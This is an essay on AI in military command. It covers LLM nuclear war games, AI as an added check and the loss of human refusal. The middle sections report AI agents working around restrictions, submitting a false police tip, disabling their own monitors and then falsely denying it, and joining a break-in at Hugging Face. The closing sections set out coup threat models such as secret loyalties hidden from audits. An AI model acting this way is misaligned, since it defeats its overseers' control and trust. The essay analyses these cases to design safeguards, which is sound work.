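War games can show what advice a language model might give in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The options were described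 in words, so the models had to work out which were more extreme. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. All-out nuclear attacks occurred but were rare, and Payne found that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. Eighteen of the 21 games ended in a knockout.

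The models' win rates changed when games had a deadline. Claude won all its games against the other two models without a deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. Each figure is based on four to eight games. Payne also reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant imminent defeat.

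Models also played aggressively in earlier experiments. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which several models tended to escalate in simpler scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

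These games cannot show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models in Payne's tournament played leaders in a contest that somebody had to win, while an adviser makes suggestions that a commander can ignore. The tournament had no human players for comparison, and people told to win the same game might also have escalated. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The models may also have treated the simulated crisis as a game. Newer models have since replaced them.

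The games are better evidence of what a test could overlook. A model that seems restrained in unhurried exercises may recommend escalation when time is short, as in a real attack. Consulting a second model might not help either. Models from three companies all avoided concessions, so a commander who consulted any two of them might never have heard a concession suggested.

### AI as an added check

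People share false beliefs too, as the crews at Minot did, so it is fairest to compare AI with the people who do the job now. An aid can improve the overall result even if it makes its users less watchful, as one did in Skitka's flight simulations.

AI could be most valuable as a check when it makes different mistakes from people. Suppose an officer misses 10% of the errors in target files. A second officer with the same training also misses 10% overall, but misses half of the errors the first officer missed, so 5% of all errors get through. An AI checker might miss 20% overall, but only a quarter of those the first officer missed, so 2.5% get through. Testers who compared only average accuracy would choose the second officer, even though the AI would let fewer errors through as a second check.

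Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that models can complement each other. They trained larger models on the answers of smaller, specialised ones across 15 language tasks. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the smaller models reached only 79.2%. The larger models gained most when they and the smaller models had made different mistakes. An armed force might therefore do better to pair its best model with a weaker one built from different data, or with simple rule-based software. On USS Vincennes, a program that compared spoken altitudes with the recorded track could have shown that the reports of a descending aircraft were wrong.

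AI can also check more material than any staff could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. A first scan of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken about 75 people a full year at a minute per record. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but the known incidents may have been the easiest to find, and Claude was checking the work of other Claude models. An earlier AI-run search had overlooked the records that contained one of the four.

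For a targeting staff, the main drawback of an AI checker would be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the checker flags 8 of them along with 5% of the correct ones. The staff would get about 58 alerts, and about one in seven would be real. If each alert took two analysts half an hour, ten pairs could examine them all in about three hours. That is a small amount of work to catch eight mistaken strikes, as long as the analysts do not start dismissing alerts because most are false.

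Average error rates also don't show how errors cluster. If 100 crews each have a 1% chance of misjudging an unusual contact, about one crew will get it wrong. If 100 batteries run the same model, with the same 1% chance of error, usually none will get it wrong, but occasionally all of them will. The average is the same, but an enemy would much prefer the second case, because one successful trick would defeat every battery at once.

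Armed forces can limit this danger by allowing the AI to object to a shot but not to approve one. If the model fails everywhere at once, they lose its objections but still have the human check. This safeguard depends on people checking as carefully as they did before the AI was introduced, which the students in Skitka's study failed to do.

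## AI that breaks restrictions, and the loss of people who can refuse

Command oversight assumes that equipment can break or give wrong answers but doesn't choose its own actions, and that only people can defy an order. Armed forces therefore screen their people, watch them and punish those who disobey. The assumption is sound for a target classifier, which may label a school as a barracks but will not look for another way to get the building on the target list. An AI agent that does staff work, such as searching files, drafting orders and passing messages, doesn't fit the assumption because it is equipment that works out its own steps towards a goal, and its operator may have forbidden some of those steps.

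Controls designed for people do not all work equally well for AI agents. The nearest equivalent to screening is testing, which is less reliable if a model can recognise a test. Monitoring may be easier, because a computer can record everything an agent does, provided the agent cannot switch the recording off. Punishment hardly carries over, because although a developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, nobody knows whether the prospect of this deters a model the way the threat of a court martial deters a soldier.

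*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate systems whose goals agree with the goals of those above them. On this definition, a commander can lose control without any AI gaining it. If information stops arriving, or a subordinate system pursues a slightly different goal, that may be enough.

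### Workarounds at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data and bypassing the limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

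According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to do nearly the opposite, by breaking off or asking for further input.

These actions can go unnoticed for a long time. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it almost twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them. The task itself was risky because it had a model act on live websites.

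Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Tests cannot strictly guarantee that control, so Anthropic will eventually have to decide what failure rate it can accept.

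### Monitors switched off at OpenAI

OpenAI's account, published on 20 October, is more troubling because its agents had weakened the safeguards themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two agents were doing routine programming inside the company. On 3 October, one of them disabled automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat app's history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other agent was moving a program and removed its monitor to match the code it was using as a template, then told the user that it had not done so.

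Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI has not determined whether this was overzealous obedience or a tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company suggested that it might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

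Clearer wording should help if the agents misread their instructions, but it will do little if they tend to evade monitoring. Two incidents are too few to tell which explanation is correct, but each agent had an instruction that it could plausibly have stretched, and a false denial can come from a careless summary of one's own work as well as from an intention to deceive. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. It is also trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable, which is useful under either explanation.

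A month earlier, OpenAI had adopted a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct from the previous six months. The system is a company-run counterpart to the repository of failures and near misses that the Senate committee proposed for autonomous weapons. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish.

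A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The break-ins by Anthropic's Claude were narrower. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that each involved a single instance of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise and never concealed evidence. In some cases the model tried to stop. The company thought such break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were much milder, so they do not contradict this, but they show Claude working around restrictions in everyday tasks.

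Some of Anthropic's 2026 case studies come closer to the work of a military staff. In separate cases, agents altered records, hid a change to software and mislabelled a transcript. In some, a model pursued its own motive against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Earlier research found that models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

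### From company software to a headquarters

None of these agents controlled a weapon. They worked in company tests or on internal software, sometimes with access to the open internet, which a classified military network would not give them. The companies described individual cases without saying how many similar tasks went well, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often a military agent would misbehave.

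But headquarters also use instructions in ordinary language, and an agent could interpret those too broadly as well. For example, an officer might tell an agent that helps prepare target files to send no messages to units in the field during a period of radio silence. The agent might later mute the alert that warns reviewers about expired target data, because an alert is a kind of message. The officer's order was sensible, but reviewers would now see a file with no warnings, even if the target data had expired. A human clerk could make the same mistake, but copies of one agent could make it at a hundred headquarters.

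Officers usually check on subordinates by asking them. The programmer at OpenAI received a false answer, so a commander would need a record that the agent can neither write nor edit. The agent should also have no permission to change the software that monitors it, whatever its instructions seem to allow, just as SUBSAFE's auditors are independent of the managers they check.

Isolation is harder for a military headquarters to copy. Anthropic could disconnect its evaluations from the internet and lose only some realism, but a staff agent that cannot reach plans, messages or databases is of little use, and it could misuse any connection it is given. A headquarters could reduce the danger by letting agents read widely but requiring a person to approve anything they send or change. If there were many requests, though, those approvals would become as hurried as the reviews of targets.

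### Orders that need many people

An agent that always obeyed would remove these dangers, but using it in place of people would remove those who can refuse an order. Armed forces have never been perfectly obedient, and some of their disobedience has been valuable. On B-59, one officer's refusal may have prevented the use of a nuclear torpedo, and Petrov declined to report a false alarm as a real attack. Disobedience can also protect a country from its own leaders, because an order to seize a parliament or fire on a crowd needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, delay or tell somebody.

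In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked, and the coup collapsed within three days, though large crowds and the plotters' hesitation also contributed. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out but did not obey it. Yoon denied giving such an order. Within three hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

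Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. Every leader, however powerful, depends on other people's work, they write. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader can use systems loyal only to the leader in place of people who might refuse. A coup would then need very few human supporters, and could happen even in an established democracy.

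The report describes two other ways to use AI to take power. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into military systems, so that they pass their security tests and later help that person take power. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use its advantage in planning, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons development. The argument concerns systems much more capable than today's staff software, but the loss of people who could refuse might begin earlier if software replaces planners and communications staff, who are often the first to see an improper order.

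A simple calculation illustrates the effect. Assume that each person whose cooperation an order requires would refuse an unlawful order 10% of the time and wrongly refuse a lawful one 1% of the time. Assume also that they decide independently and that one refusal stops the order.

| People needed | Chance that someone stops an unlawful order | Chance that someone stops a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
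| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |

A leader who replaced 18 of the 20 people with obedient AI would therefore raise the chance that an unlawful order is carried out from 12% to 81%. The real increase could be larger, because the leader could choose which two people remained. Lawful orders would also be carried out more reliably, which gives an honest government a good reason to make the same change.

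Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to someone. A president with a fully obedient force would have more control than any predecessor, while the legislature and the public could have much less. The president might also be wrong about the force's obedience. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have pushed aside many of the people able to check the AI, and would be in a poor position if it later stopped following instructions.

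### How much human refusal is worth

One refusal is often not enough. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. The Chinese army replaced him and sent his troops in, and he went to prison. At My Lai in 1968, US soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians. A few soldiers refused to shoot, but the killing went on. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from outside the unit, landed between soldiers and villagers, and his reports helped end the massacre.

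Experiments also suggest that many people obey when they should not. In Stanley Milgram's best-known study, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 continued to the maximum. Critics have since argued that some of the men suspected the shocks were fake. In another version, two actors sat beside the participant and openly refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. People are therefore more likely to refuse when they see others refuse. A soldier surrounded by obedient machines would have fewer such examples, so replacing half a unit with machines could reduce refusals by more than half.

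The independence that the Alpha unit's officers showed can also let soldiers block the policy of a legitimate, elected government. In March 1914 dozens of British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would accept dismissal rather than act against opponents of Irish self-government, which an elected government was passing into law. Ministers gave the officers a written assurance and then disowned it, but they could no longer count on the army.

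These cases weaken the claim that human refusal is a dependable safeguard, but much of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* still holds. Even suspecting that the army might refuse gives a would-be dictator a reason not to give the order, and historians can rarely count coups that nobody attempted. Replacing a few reluctant officers, as China did in 1989, is also easier when thousands of others are willing to serve. Workers and officials outside the armed forces can still resist by striking, though they too will have less leverage if AI can do their jobs.

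### An AI that can refuse

To preserve the check, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers design and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to advanced capabilities with several parties. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Using several suppliers would stop a hidden loyalty in one company's AI from spreading through an entire force, but it would help less with an accidental flaw that the suppliers' models share. Audits are difficult because a system built to conceal a loyalty would hide it most carefully when it detected an audit.

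Building refusal into the AI could in principle work better than relying on soldiers. If every copy of a model makes the same decision and refuses a given unlawful order 95% of the time, the order goes through 5% of the time, compared with 12% for the 20 people in the table. But a leader can reword the request and try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 64%. A colonel who has refused once remembers the request and may warn others, whereas an AI's refusal warns others only if the software reports it to an office that the leader does not control.

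The AI would also need a standard for refusing. Under military law in many countries, soldiers are expected to presume that orders are lawful and to disobey those that plainly are not. A similar rule would suit an AI better than general permission to judge its commanders, since it cannot check the facts that most orders depend on. An AI following this rule would refuse an order to arrest a legislature, but it could easily help carry out a plan whose author had supplied false intelligence or divided the work into harmless-looking tasks.

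Even after the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, it is consistent to want an AI that obeys restrictions but refuses plainly unlawful orders, provided that it refuses by stopping openly and telling a person. It should do the same when it meets a restriction. In both cases, it should not search for another route, sabotage the work or conceal what it has done. Training a model to distinguish reliably between open refusal and evasion is harder, because a model that has learned to put its own judgment above one instruction may do so with others.

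Refusal can also be dangerous. If a model deployed in a thousand copies wrongly refused orders during a missile attack, every copy would fail at once, and the crews might not have time to take over. The case for refusal is much stronger when force is used inside a country, because the government can usually wait an hour to ask a court or a legislature whether an order is valid.

In their dispute over who sets the rules for military AI, Anthropic and the Pentagon each objected to leaving the decision to the other. Letting a supplier set the rules gives an unelected company a veto over the armed forces, and the company could hide exceptions for itself. If the armed forces set them, a leader planning a coup could order them removed. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from blocking military AI, which makes refusal under a supplier's rules harder to arrange.

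A legislature could write the rules into law, publish them and apply double verification to them by requiring two separate institutions to consent to any change in the software that applies them. Changes would be slow, but rules against seizing a parliament should seldom need revising. A government could also keep people in the few posts where refusal would matter most, such as those responsible for issuing weapons or relaying orders to use force at home. In the example above, keeping five people instead of two would raise the chance of stopping an unlawful order from 19% to 41%, but it would also raise the chance of stopping a lawful one from 2% to 5%.
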